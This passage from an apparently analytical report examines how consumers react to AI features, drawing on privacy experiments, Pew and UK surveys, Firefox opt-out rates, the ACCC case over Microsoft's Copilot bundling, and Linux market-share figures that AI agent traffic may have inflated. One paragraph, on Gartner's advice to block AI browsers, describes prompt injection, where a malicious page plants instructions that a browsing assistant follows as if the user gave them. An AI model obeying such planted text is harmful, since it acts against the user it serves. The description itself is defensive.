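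When participants were told the probability was 30%, about half chose the personalised basket, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When they were told only the range, 56% chose it in the lottery group, compared with 42% when a leak would expose their preferences and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income. The difference between the two kinds of data could be due to chance.

The middle of the range in the vague warning was 30%, and even at 50% the personalised basket was worth as much on average as the standard one. People seem to have refused because they didn't know the size of the privacy threat, not because the deal was worse. A vendor could therefore lose fewer users by publishing an exact figure, without storing anyone's data more safely. Erlei and colleagues did not test a default, since everyone who shared data had to click to confirm it.

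### The words "artificial intelligence"

Vendors also decide whether to call a feature AI. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments by Cicek, Gursoy and Lu. In one, people read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". Across many kinds of goods and services, people were less willing to buy when the description mentioned AI, especially for products they saw as risky. Cicek attributes this to the term lowering emotional trust. Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that the comparison was between "AI" and "high tech", so some of the difference may reflect the appeal of "high tech".

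Other results are mixed. Pierre, Wang and Zambrano Rodriguez, in *Exploring the influence of ‘artificial intelligence’ mentions in advertising and persuasion knowledge*, ran two experiments with about 300 people each. An advertisement for a fictitious brand did worse when it mentioned AI, and people found it more manipulative. In the second experiment, mentioning AI made people more willing to buy, and the researchers suggest that well-known brands may benefit from doing so. Most vendors that have added AI to everyday software are very well known. Hollenbeck, in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, reports later research by Gursoy in which disclosing AI lowered trust in services that depend on personal contact, such as dining recommendations, but did not have the same effect on functional services such as check-in.

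Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image, some of them labelled. The type of image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But demand was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI, even when it was a real photograph. The researchers did not assign people's beliefs about the images, so this gap may exist because people who already distrusted the outlet were quicker to suspect AI.

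Where the term "artificial intelligence" does put buyers off, a vendor can drop it from the description and keep the feature. This is even cheaper than providing an off switch, but it changes neither the feature's risk nor the user's control over it.

### What people would pay for privacy and safety

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and a few other features, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature is worth. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each made six choices between two invented subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price, in whether people at the company could read conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content.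 Zou, who works for a company called Profound, estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar changed the chance that people would choose a plan. The value of a feature is then

monthly value in dollars = effect of the feature / effect of one dollar of price.

| Feature of the plan | Estimated value per month |
|---|---|
| Nobody at the company reads conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
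| No training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value users placed on avoiding human readers rose to $15.24, and the value they placed on avoiding training rose to $4.35. These choices were hypothetical, and people may pay less when the money is real. Only 18% of the same users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

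The feature that people valued most could conflict with safety. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compares the data practices of five chatbot providers and notes that they share data with outside contractors for purposes including safety auditing. Users usually can't tell who may see their conversations. Suppose a provider reviews some chats to find people planning violence. A customer who leaves for a service without human review gains privacy, but may make people who have never used either service less safe.

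At least in medicine, accuracy is closer to the ordinary meaning of safety. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked 957 women at a hospital in China's Hebei Province to choose one of two hypothetical chatbots or neither. The women strongly preferred a chatbot with 100% accurate answers, but no developer can promise that. The researchers recommend free access, so a strong preference for accuracy doesn't necessarily create a market in which patients pay for it.

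Certification could help people find safer products if they respond to it sensibly. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) asked 100 German speakers to rate fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a red, yellow or green label showing how well they met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. A better label made people trust a product more, and they were more willing to use it and pay extra for it. They rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one.

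If labels were voluntary, that last result would help careless vendors. A product that deserved red could do better with no label, because buyers would assume it was average, though the buyers in Akerlof's used-car model are more suspicious. Pfeuffer also assigned the colours at random, without assessing the products, so the experiment shows that people respond to a label but not that they can recognise a reliable one.

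Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues could bid real money for a label that guaranteed a second round without leaks. The label could add at most 15 coins (30 cents) to their earnings. People who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins, and people who had refused it bid 13.6. But these averages include the lottery groups, who bid to avoid a random surcharge and offered about as much as people who faced a leak. Much of the demand may therefore be for certainty about costs, with privacy adding little. People did raise their bids by about three coins after an actual leak, but not after losing the lottery.

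### Assistants that remember their users

Leaving an AI assistant can be harder than leaving a search engine, because the assistant may have stored years of conversations. Zou argues that chat history, saved preferences and uploaded files make switching harder, but does not estimate by how much. About 43% of the users in that survey already relied on different assistants for different tasks, so no single company has their whole record.

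Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that such a record also gives the vendor power. They reason that in most human relationships both sides forget, which makes it easier to forgive and to change, and limits how far either can use the past against the other. A computer system keeps information unless someone designs the system to delete it. With each conversation the vendor's record grows while the user's memory fades, until the user needs the assistant to reconstruct their past conversations. In one example, a user disputes a refused loan, and the provider cites old conversations of which the user has no copy. They distinguish this from Akerlof's problem because the user was there when the information was created but can no longer recall it.

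Dorri and Zwick report no data and offer all of this as hypotheses for others to test. They expect the imbalance to matter more in long relationships with high stakes, such as those involving health or money, and less when users can see and delete what the system has stored. They also allow that people comfortable with technology may find the assistant's memory mainly helpful.

The vendor has a commercial reason to keep these records. One provider that Christakis examines turns on personalised advertising by default, which uses past chats and stored memories if the memory feature is also on.

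Import tools make it easier to leave. With Anthropic's, for example, new users ask their old chatbot to write out what it remembers about them, then paste the answer into Claude. This can transfer facts such as a user's job or diet, but it misses anything the old chatbot leaves out, and it doesn't transfer the conversations themselves.

European law gives people some rights to take their data with them. The General Data Protection Regulation lets them request a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided. The Digital Markets Act goes further for very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". These companies must give users free tools to move both the data they provided and the data their activity generated, with continuous access. This duty covers only designated services, so it doesn't help someone whose assistant isn't one of them. The Data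 Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers and gives users of connected devices access to the data they generate. It is less clear how the Act applies to a personal chatbot. None of these laws requires the new vendor to use the data a customer brings.

Moving a memory can also work against the user's reason for leaving, because two companies will hold the same medical history unless the user deletes the original.

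### The limits of a short experiment

In these experiments, researchers decide which alternatives people can choose. Allcott and colleagues offered two search engines, and Zou offered two plans. Zou's participants could also reject both plans, but the estimates leave out those answers, and so leave out the people most likely to give up AI altogether. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a planned study in the AEA RCT Registry, will measure how often people choose no assistant, including when one option comes from a public provider.

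The experiments are also limited by their short duration. The search experiment lasted two months, long enough for people to forget a setting but perhaps not for a vendor to notice that they have left and change its product. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, leaks cost participants 60 cents within the same session, whereas a real leak might cause harm years later, when the victim no longer remembers which company had the data.

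Researchers also rarely vary a product's actual safety, partly because exposing participants to danger would be unethical, but they can more easily vary a safeguard. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested different chatbot responses to requests that safety rules might restrict. People's opinions depended mostly on whether the response matched their expectations and how compliant it seemed, and less on the motive behind the request. A chatbot that rightly refuses a dangerous request may therefore still annoy the person who made it.

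## Surveys and opt-out records: what people say and what they switch off

Surveys can reach people who would rather have no AI assistant at all, whom Zou's estimates leave out. Many such surveys exist, and they generally find widespread distrust of AI companies. Records of what users switch off are rarer because vendors seldom publish them.

### Growing use, steady distrust

One of the best recent surveys is by Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, which questioned 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and published its exact wording. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points. But the overall response rate, counting refusals at every stage of recruitment, was only 3%, so the survey may have missed people who dislike giving out information about themselves.

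*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of these adults "ever use" an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. In 2024, 33% said they had "ever used" one. The change in wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because someone who tried a chatbot once and gave it up would answer yes to the old question and no to the new one.

Distrust did not change over the same period. When asked how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 38% of people answered "not too much" and 21% "none". The total, 59%, was the same in August 2024. A CNN poll published on the same day as the Pew results found even more distrust, according to ABC News, with 69% trusting AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

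Among American adults, 49% use chatbots and 59% have little or no confidence in the companies behind AI, so at least 8% must be in both groups. The real overlap is probably much larger. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%). Among people aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots and 35% expect harm to society.

The 2,502 respondents who did not use chatbots also gave their reasons, and could name several major ones. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about how their personal information would be used for 54%, and distrust of the answers for 45%. Some 29% said they didn't know how to use a chatbot, and 3% feared that others would judge them. The 54% who cited personal information are about 28% of all adults, so companies are losing many potential users over privacy if better protections would win them over.

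The survey offered only those five reasons. Someone who avoids chatbots because of what AI may do to jobs, or because they fear losing control of very capable systems, could at best say they weren't interested. So the survey can't show how many people stay away for the sake of others.

It also provides little evidence about AI built into other software. When the researchers asked which kind of AI came to mind first, 29% of people named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. Yet 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results. Another 10% weren't sure whether they ever had, so they are unlikely to know whether a summary has misled them.

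### Britons who limit AI and can't avoid it

A British survey asked more directly about refusal and found that 42% of people deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of privacy and security (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 10 July 2026). In the full report, Devlin and Stilgoe's *AI: the growing UK pushback* adds that people don't reject AI simply because they lack the skills. Members of Generation Z are overwhelmingly confident that they can use AI and are more likely than others to use it regularly, but they are also more likely to limit their use and to think that AI has more risks than benefits.

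"Limiting" can mean anything from refusing to touch a chatbot to using one all day at work but never mentioning one's health to it. Someone who only withholds health information is still a customer, and the vendor sees at most a somewhat shorter chat history, as it would from a user with less to ask. A good part of the 42% may therefore put no pressure on anyone.

Roar News, the student newspaper at King's, reports that 70% of respondents also thought avoiding exposure to AI would be difficult or impossible. One respondent wrote that "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". Vendors' usage data would not distinguish this person from a satisfied daily user.

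Other British surveys also find people who worry about AI and use it anyway. When the national statistics office asked adults in June 2026 what negative effects AI could have, 81% named the difficulty of telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a higher risk of cybercrime (ONS, 2026). About 41% did not think AI could have any positive effect on their lives. But according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half of Britons use AI every week.

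Fake news and cybercrime can reach people who never open a chatbot, so cancelling a subscription gives almost no protection against them. But users can at least partly protect their personal data by no longer giving it to a company, which may be why people who limit their use mostly mention privacy and security.

### A poll of 104 readers

Much higher figures for refusal are easy to find. In a reader poll in Singh's article on AI-free technology, which asked what is more important, 64% chose fewer AI features, 26% better AI controls and 2% more AI features, while 8% had no preference. The poll had 104 votes when these figures appeared.

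The poll's 104 voters selected themselves by opening an article that argues for technology without AI and then deciding to vote. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, which would still leave a clear majority for fewer features, but that margin doesn't account for self-selection. Suppose only 20% of the site's readers want fewer AI features, but they are seven times as likely as the rest to find the poll and vote. For every 1,000 readers, their share of the vote would be (200 × 7) / (200 × 7 + 800), or about 64%. Collecting more votes in the same way would not correct this bias.

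The question is useful because it asks people to choose between less AI and more control, which few surveys do. It would be even better if it offered a third choice, AI features that are less likely to cause harm.

### Firefox builds a switch

Mozilla provides a rare figure for what people do. In December 2025 it appointed Enzor-DeMeo as chief executive and announced that Firefox would evolve into a "modern AI browser". He had told interviewers the AI features would be optional, but users were furious. He calls their reaction "a gut punch" and says he deserved it. Mozilla then rushed to release the switch he had ordered for turning off AI features, partly because of the backlash and partly because he, too, was tired of seeing AI pop up everywhere.

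The switch, called AI Controls, arrived on computers with Firefox 148 in February 2026. A single setting blocks all of the browser's AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later, and hides the messages that promote them. Users can instead turn off features one at a time: page translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews, and a sidebar that opens chatbots from other companies. Updates don't reset their choices. The switch doesn't affect websites, so someone who blocks everything can still get Google's AI summary when searching with Google in Firefox.

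In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features. "Almost nobody used it," Enzor-DeMeo writes. For a browser with 200 million users, 1% would still be two million people. He doesn't say how many users the percentages are based on, whether they include people whose version of Firefox lacks the switch, or how Mozilla counted users who have disabled telemetry. The total share who turned off any AI is 3% if that figure includes people who turned everything off, and 4% if it doesn't.

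The simplest explanation is that most Firefox users don't mind its AI. Many of them liked translation and were more likely to turn off features that seemed closer to generative AI. Some may never have come across the features. Singh describes Firefox's AI as something users opt into, and a person who has never opened the chatbot sidebar has little reason to look for a way to turn it off. Mozilla could check this by comparing people who had seen or used a feature with those who hadn't.

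Perhaps many users don't know the switch exists. Suppose one user in ten opens the AI settings, and one in ten of those turns everything off. Then only 1% of all users have opted out, although 10% of those who saw the switch used it. People who open those settings probably dislike AI more than most, so if everyone saw the switch, the share opting out would fall between 1% and 10%. Mozilla could test this by asking a random group of users a plain question about AI when they start the browser, with both answers equally easy to choose. Even then, few might opt out, just as few switched when Allcott and colleagues offered Google users Bing in this way.

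Another possibility is that the angriest users left before the switch arrived. This could explain some of the missing refusals, but many users would have had to leave to explain most of them. If 1% of the remaining users turned AI off completely, then about 9% of the original users would have had to leave over AI for the two groups together to make up 10%. A loss of that size within about ten weeks should show up in counts of Firefox users. Mozilla could also look for people who left in December or January and came back once they could block AI.

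Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI. He cites the Pew survey and argues instead that users value being able to turn AI off even if they never do. This is plausible, since most people with home insurance make no claim in a given year but would still object if the insurer cancelled the policy. But he built the switch and runs a company that markets itself on choice, and his figures fit indifference just as well. Counting clicks can't distinguish the two explanations, because users who value the switch without using it look the same in the data as users who don't care. A better test would be to tell a random half of new users about the switch and compare how many in each half still use Firefox six months later.

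Neither explanation gives vendors much reason to make their AI safer. A vendor can add AI and lose almost nobody if most users are indifferent to it. If users instead want an off switch that they will never use, the vendor can include one at little cost and keep nearly everyone.

The features users switch off are slightly more encouraging. Firefox translates pages on the user's own computer, while the chatbots in its sidebar run on other companies' servers, which exposes more of the user's data. If users turned off the sidebar more often than translation, they kept the more private feature more often, though perhaps for some other reason.

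### Microsoft's cheaper plan without Copilot

Opting out in Firefox is free and takes a few clicks. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which took Microsoft to the Federal Court in October 2025, says opting out was much harder for the company's Australian customers.

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia and raised the annual price from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family. The ACCC alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that Microsoft used two e-mails and a blog post to tell about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft allegedly did not mention the Classic plans, which kept the old features at the old price without Copilot. The ACCC says subscribers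 could find those plans only by going to their account, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

So subscribers had to start cancelling their subscription to learn that they could drop only Copilot. The ACCC alleges that this was deliberate. According to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, the ACCC told the court that hiding the Classic plans had "minimised the number of consumers opting out". If all 2.7 million subscribers paid the increase on annual plans for one year, Microsoft would collect an extra A$108 million to A$135 million, depending on how many had each plan.

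The regulator, the ACCC, learned of the Classic plans largely from customers. Some had discovered the plans while cancelling and reported this to the ACCC, and others had discussed the changes on Reddit. Too few customers tried to leave to make Microsoft advertise the cheaper plan, but what they found helped start a lawsuit. Hirschman treated exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) as alternatives, but here some customers complained about what they had learned while trying to leave.

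On 6 November 2025, ten days after the ACCC filed its case, Microsoft (2025) apologised and said it could have been clearer. It e-mailed Australian subscribers about the Classic plans and promised those who switched by 31 December a refund of the price difference, starting from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. Classic subscribers would keep getting security updates but might not get new features. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users* reports that some customers then received a faulty refund link. The ACCC said it would keep seeking penalties and redress in court.

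The case had not reached a judgment by July 2026, when the Australian law firm Maddocks described Microsoft's defence. Microsoft admits that the e-mails and the blog post left out the Classic plans, but argues that software subscribers expect continual change, so adding Copilot was an ordinary update. It describes Classic as a temporary "retention offer" for people who had already started to cancel, and points out that its e-mails told subscribers where to manage their plans. A blog post and a support article in January 2025 also mentioned the option to switch. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) concludes that Microsoft will struggle to persuade the court, because an ordinary reader of the e-mails would probably have assumed that no cheaper choice existed. The maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million.

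Regulators elsewhere have responded differently to similar conduct. New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a complaint from the consumer organisation Consumer NZ (Gelling, 2025, *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*). In Britain, Microsoft gave existing subscribers Copilot at no extra cost until their subscriptions ran out, then moved them by default to a more expensive plan, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. The CMA began its investigation on 27 July 2026 and has promised an update by the end of the year, according to its case notice, *Microsoft* (2026). It has made no finding against the company.

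Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, notes that the British regulator is concerned with disclosure, not the AI itself. If the ACCC wins, Australians may get money back and a clearer choice, but Copilot will carry the same risks as before for everyone who keeps it.

The refund offer could still be useful as evidence, because Microsoft offered the choice to subscribers who had never looked for it. The number who accepted would show how much an opt-out record can understate refusal when the vendor hides the option. Price complicates this, since somebody who likes Copilot might give it up to save A$50 a year. But in January 2025 Microsoft also introduced a setting that disables Copilot without lowering the bill, so people have no financial reason to use it. Comparing the number who use that setting with the number on Classic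 would help to separate dislike of AI from dislike of the price.

### When an employer switches it off

Employers can turn off AI for thousands of people at once, regardless of what each of them thinks of it. In December 2025 the technology advisory firm Gartner told heads of security to block all AI browsers for the time being. These browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, have an assistant that can read the user's current page and carry out tasks on sites where the user is logged in.

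Gartner's reasons were mainly about safety. The assistant may send browsing history and the contents of open tabs to the vendor's servers. A malicious web page can contain instructions that the assistant follows as if they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection. The assistant can also make expensive mistakes without any attacker, such as booking the wrong flight. Gartner also worried that employees would have it complete their compulsory security training.

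A vendor learns much more from this than from a consumer who clicks an off switch, because Gartner named the faults and said a company might accept an AI browser after checking the security of the service behind it. The vendor could hope to win the customer back by fixing those faults, but not by hiding an icon. Still, heads of security have their own reasons for caution, since they are likely to be blamed for a leak and unlikely to get credit for the time colleagues save.

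In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because its cybersecurity office feared that House data would leak to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025 the House announced that staff would get a version with stronger data protection. But Microsoft had already been planning versions for government when the ban began, so the ban may have made little difference to its plans.

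The House and Gartner's clients were mainly protecting their own information. Some of that information is about outsiders, such as citizens who write to their representatives or hospital patients, so they benefit too. An employer has less reason to block a tool that mostly harms strangers, unless it expects to be sued.

### Why surveys and records disagree

The figures for refusal range from 1% to 51%, depending on what counts as refusing:

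| Measure | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use chatbots | 51% | US adults, February 2026 |
| Deliberately limit their use of AI | 42% | UK survey, July 2026 |
| Do not use chatbots and are "not at all likely" to within a year | About 20% | US adults, February 2026 |
| Turned off specific AI features | 3% | Firefox users, 2026 |
| Turned off all AI features | 1% | Firefox users, 2026 |

The third figure, which combines two of the Pew results, is the 40% of chatbot non-users who said they were not at all likely to start within a year.

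Much of the gap between surveys and opt-out records comes from measuring different things. A person can avoid chatbots by never opening one, and no vendor records that as an opt-out. The same person may be happy to let Firefox translate a page. Someone who has never changed a setting can also be counted among the 42% who limit their use of AI.

People can also say in a survey that they limit their use of AI without having to find a menu, give up a spelling checker or risk breaking something. Some may exaggerate because they think limiting AI sounds sensible. The users in Zou's survey likewise valued privacy highly in hypothetical choices, though few had ever paid for it.

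Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because people often view AI in general differently from their own use of it. In the Pew survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. A user who thinks AI will damage society but finds it handy for writing letters isn't necessarily inconsistent. Because the harm they fear falls on other people, even sincere and widespread worry about AI can lead very few users to leave.

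Opt-out records can also overstate refusal. When one administrator blocks a feature for 5,000 employees, telemetry may show 5,000 users without it. A subscriber who moves to a Classic plan to save money looks the same in the records as one who moves because they object to AI.

A vendor that wanted to know more would have to combine survey answers and opt-out records for the same people. It could ask a random sample of users who turn a feature off why they did so, offering choices such as clutter, price, errors, privacy and harm to others, and ask users who keep it on what worries them about it. If most of the first group chose clutter and many of the second chose privacy, opt-outs would mainly press the vendor to make the product tidier, even though the users who kept the feature had more reason to want it safer.

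## Migration counts: operating systems, browsers and search engines

Users who give up Windows, Chrome or Google Search altogether, rather than turning off a feature and staying, should show up in public estimates of how many people use each product. In the summer of 2026, a widely quoted estimate showed a sudden rise in the use of Linux, a free operating system that comes in many versions, called distributions, and that most people have to install themselves. An article on the French developers' site Developpez.com, *Windows passe sous 60 % de parts de marché mondiale*, linked the figures to a "massive rejection" of Windows 11, the current version of Windows, which comes with Copilot.

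None of these estimates records why anyone switched, and some of them don't count people at all.

### What each count measures

The Linux figures came from Statcounter, a company whose tracking code lets website owners see their traffic. According to Statcounter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, more than a million sites carry the code, which records over 3 billion page views a month and the operating system used for each. An operating system's share is its page views divided by all page views.

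Statcounter chooses to count page views instead of visitors. In its example, someone loads one page in browser A and 500 in browser B, and counting visitors would misleadingly give each browser a half share. But when views are counted, one very busy machine can count as much as hundreds of ordinary ones. Statcounter doesn't adjust for the size of countries either. In July 2022 it recorded 432 million page views from Turkey and 213 million from China, so Turkey had about twice China's influence on the global figures. Statcounter removes the views it can detect as coming from bots, which are programs that load pages automatically, and may revise its figures for 45 days after publication.

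Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, directly sees requests to about 25 million internet properties. Its *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* says Cloudflare identifies browsers mainly by the user agent, a line of text that identifies the browser and operating system. Ad blockers can stop tracking code but not this method, which matters if Linux users block trackers more often than other people. The method depends on user agents being accurate and on Cloudflare's customers being typical of the web. Cloudflare's public statistics site, Radar, can also separate probable human requests from probable bot requests.

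Valve, which runs the games store Steam, surveys its users' computers every month. 2game.info's *Steamの11月の調査でLinuxが4.18% SteamOSは約2.8倍に* (2026) notes that taking part is voluntary. Web traffic from bots can't distort the survey, but it covers only people who play games on Steam, and the sample changes each month. GaugeDB's *Steam Linux Market Share* (2026) shows an extreme case from October 2017, when users of Simplified Chinese rose from 29.54% to 56.12% of the sample and Linux fell from 0.60% to 0.32%. If none of the Chinese-language users ran Linux, the change in the sample would have cut Linux's share to 0.37% even with no one giving it up.

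### Linux's sudden rise

Pomeyrol (2026), in *Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter*, follows Statcounter's worldwide figures for Linux through the year. They differ sharply from the Steam figures for the same months:

| 2026 | Linux, Statcounter | Linux, Steam |
|---|---|---|
| May | 3.81% | 3.99% |
| June | 5.59% | 3.69% |
| July | 7.51% | 4.01% |
| August | 8.76% | 3.90% |
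| September | 4.54% | 3.05% |
| Latest, reported in early December | 6.12% | 4.18% |

Statcounter's figure for Linux more than doubled in three months and then lost almost all of the gain in one. If page views stood for computers, the September fall would mean that at least 67 million computers stopped running Linux within a month, shortly after a similar number had started. Microsoft puts Windows 11 alone at 1.6 billion PCs, and 4.2% of that is about 67 million.

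The figures for individual countries also make a mass migration unlikely. Fikar, in *V USA je podíl Linuxu na desktopu podle Statcounter přes 10 %*, gives Linux's share in July as 11.92% in the United States and 3.85% in Canada. Canadians use the same Windows with the same Copilot, so a revolt against it should have crossed the border. For North America as a whole, Fikar has Linux rising from 3.56% in May to 6.14% in June and 10.65% in July. (Some reports, including TechSpot's *Linux just cracked 10% desktop usage in North America* (2026), attach a figure of 10.61% to June, which makes the jump look even more abrupt.)

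Some Windows users may still have switched, but something else must explain most of the rise and fall. One possible explanation is a change in how Statcounter labels traffic it cannot identify. When Statcounter first published its June data, "unknown" gained the most from the fall in Windows, not Linux or macOS, according to Spider's Web's *Windows się kończy, ale to nie Apple go dobija* (2026). That first version put Linux at 4.39% worldwide, and later revisions raised it to 5.59%. Pomeyrol notes that the "unknown" category has since disappeared from the table.

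DoNews' *Linux北美桌面网页访问占比首破10%*, an automatically generated news item, attributes most of the July rise in North America to this relabelling. It gives June shares of 9.24% for "unknown" and 5.52% for Linux. If these figures are right, moving a little over half of the unknown traffic to Linux would account for the whole increase. But relabelling doesn't explain who or what produced the traffic, or why Linux's share halved in September.

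### AI agents that look like Linux users

The traffic may have come from AI agents and other bots, many of which run on Linux servers. Windows Latest (2026), a news site about Windows, checked this against Cloudflare Radar's figures for desktop traffic in North America. Over three months, Linux accounted for about 4.7% of the requests that Cloudflare classified as probably human, Windows for about 65% and macOS for about 28%. When the site included automated traffic, Linux averaged 16% and reached 26% on some days.

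The 16% may describe bots alone, because the site's chart carries the label "likely automated". Fikar found 9.2% for all North American desktop traffic over four weeks. The three figures would fit together if bots made about 40% of the requests:

0.6 × 4.7% + 0.4 × 16% ≈ 9.2%.

Windows Latest also found that the daily shares of Linux and Windows within automated traffic moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.91. This adds little, because the shares have to add up to 100%. When macOS's share barely changes, any rise in Linux's share means a nearly equal fall in Windows' share, whatever caused it.

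Other articles repeat the same check but hardly confirm it independently. Harper (2026), in *Linux Desktop Market Share Surge Past 10% May Be AI Bot Driven*, credits it to Windows Latest, and Gizchina's *Linux Didn't Take Over North America—AI Bots Did* (2026) gives the same human-only percentages. Gizchina adds that Brazil had no such spike, while the United States and Canada have the world's densest concentration of AI data centres. Canada's 3.85% doesn't fit the data-centre explanation well, unless nearly all the bots were in the United States.

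marcie, an anonymous user of the forum network Lemmy, objects that Cloudflare treats the default browsers of many Linux distributions as bots. If so, Linux's true share of human traffic is higher than 4.7%. Windows Latest concedes that the filter makes mistakes, though it mentions only bots that pass as people. But if the filter always excluded the same fraction of Linux users, the data would still show a rise if their number doubled. These errors could hide the summer's surge only if the filter excluded new Linux users much more often than existing ones.

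The bot explanation is therefore the most likely, but nobody has proved it. Cloudflare's figures show that bots inflate Linux's share of Cloudflare's traffic, but Statcounter removes the bots it recognises, and it isn't known how many agents get past its filter. Statcounter has acknowledged that some of the new Linux traffic could be automated, according to TechSpot, but it hasn't explained the September fall. Statcounter might have begun to catch the agents, or they might have started to identify themselves as something else. The rise to 6.12% is also unexplained.

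If agents did cause the surge, people mistook AI use for users leaving Windows. Suppose someone on a Windows laptop asks an AI agent to compare hotels, and the agent opens 200 pages from a Linux server. If Statcounter didn't recognise the agent, it would record 200 page views for Linux, even though the person was still using Windows.

### Linux among gamers

Steam's figures are better evidence that some people are moving, although single months can mislead here too. GaugeDB lists Linux at 2.23% in February 2026 and 5.33% in March, but a change in the sample is a likelier explanation than a doubling of Linux gamers in a month. Linux then fell for three months, to 3.69% in June, when Windows 11 passed 70% (Hales, 2026, *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*). After the May survey, Hales (2026) asked in *"A real shame": Linux's market share in Steam drops* whether Microsoft was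 repairing its reputation. Three monthly falls from an exceptionally high figure can't show that it was. Linux's share has gone up and down since, and reached 4.18% in November.

Averages over a year are more reliable than single monthly surveys. Linux's share on Steam averaged 3.82% in the twelve surveys to November 2026, up from 2.53% in the twelve before. That gain of 1.29 percentage points equals about 1.4% of Windows' share.

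Some Linux gamers never left Windows in any meaningful sense. They bought a Steam Deck, Valve's handheld console, which comes with a Linux system called SteamOS. Multiplying GaugeDB's yearly averages separates SteamOS from other versions of Linux:

| Year | SteamOS, share of all Steam computers | Other Linux, share of all Steam computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
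| 2025 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 2026, to November | 0.9% | 3.0% |

SteamOS has hardly grown since 2024, while other Linux has more than doubled. (2game.info reports that SteamOS jumped from 8.09% of Linux computers in October 2026 to 21.66% in November, but GaugeDB already has it at 21.98% in October. Steam lists each release of a system separately, so the jump may only be a matter of which releases each site added together.)

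Other Linux has grown by about 1.8 percentage points since 2024, or 1.9% of Windows' share. Even if all of this growth came from users leaving Windows because of AI, the loss would be far below the 9.1% at which the hypothetical vendor in the section on economic theory would drop its feature. Many users must have switched for other reasons, and some of the computers may never have run Windows.

### The end of Windows 10

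One of those other reasons is that Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Shortly beforehand, *Operating system/Windows distribution (end of August 2025)* (2025) remarked that Windows 11 was really the only option for many users. But Windows 11 officially requires a security chip and a fairly recent processor, which many older PCs lack. Their owners could buy another computer, keep using Windows 10 or install a different operating system. Someone who installed Linux on an old laptop to avoid buying a new one may have had no opinion about Copilot.

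Most people who gave up Windows 10 seem to have moved to Windows 11. In the November 2026 Steam survey, Windows 11 ran on 78.20% of Windows computers and Windows 10 on 21.68%. Among all computers surveyed, Windows 10's share fell by about 0.8 percentage points that month, while Windows 11's rose by nearly 0.7 and Linux's by 0.2. These are net changes, because the survey doesn't track individual machines. Still, if users were leaving Windows in large numbers over its AI, Windows 11's share should have fallen, but it is growing.

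New hardware doesn't seem to explain all of that growth. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* cites the popularity of an older graphics card as evidence that gamers aren't rushing to buy new machines. Many presumably upgraded PCs that already met the requirements. The requirements matter most for the minority whose PCs didn't meet them, and Steam doesn't report how many of those PCs now run Linux.

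Linux has also become better for gaming. Gizchina credits SteamOS with bringing gamers to Linux, where many found distributions suited to gaming and performance, such as Bazzite and CachyOS. Those two ran on almost a quarter of Linux computers on Steam in November. Their popularity suggests that gaming mattered to many switchers, though someone who left Windows because of Copilot and still wanted to play games would probably choose the same distributions.

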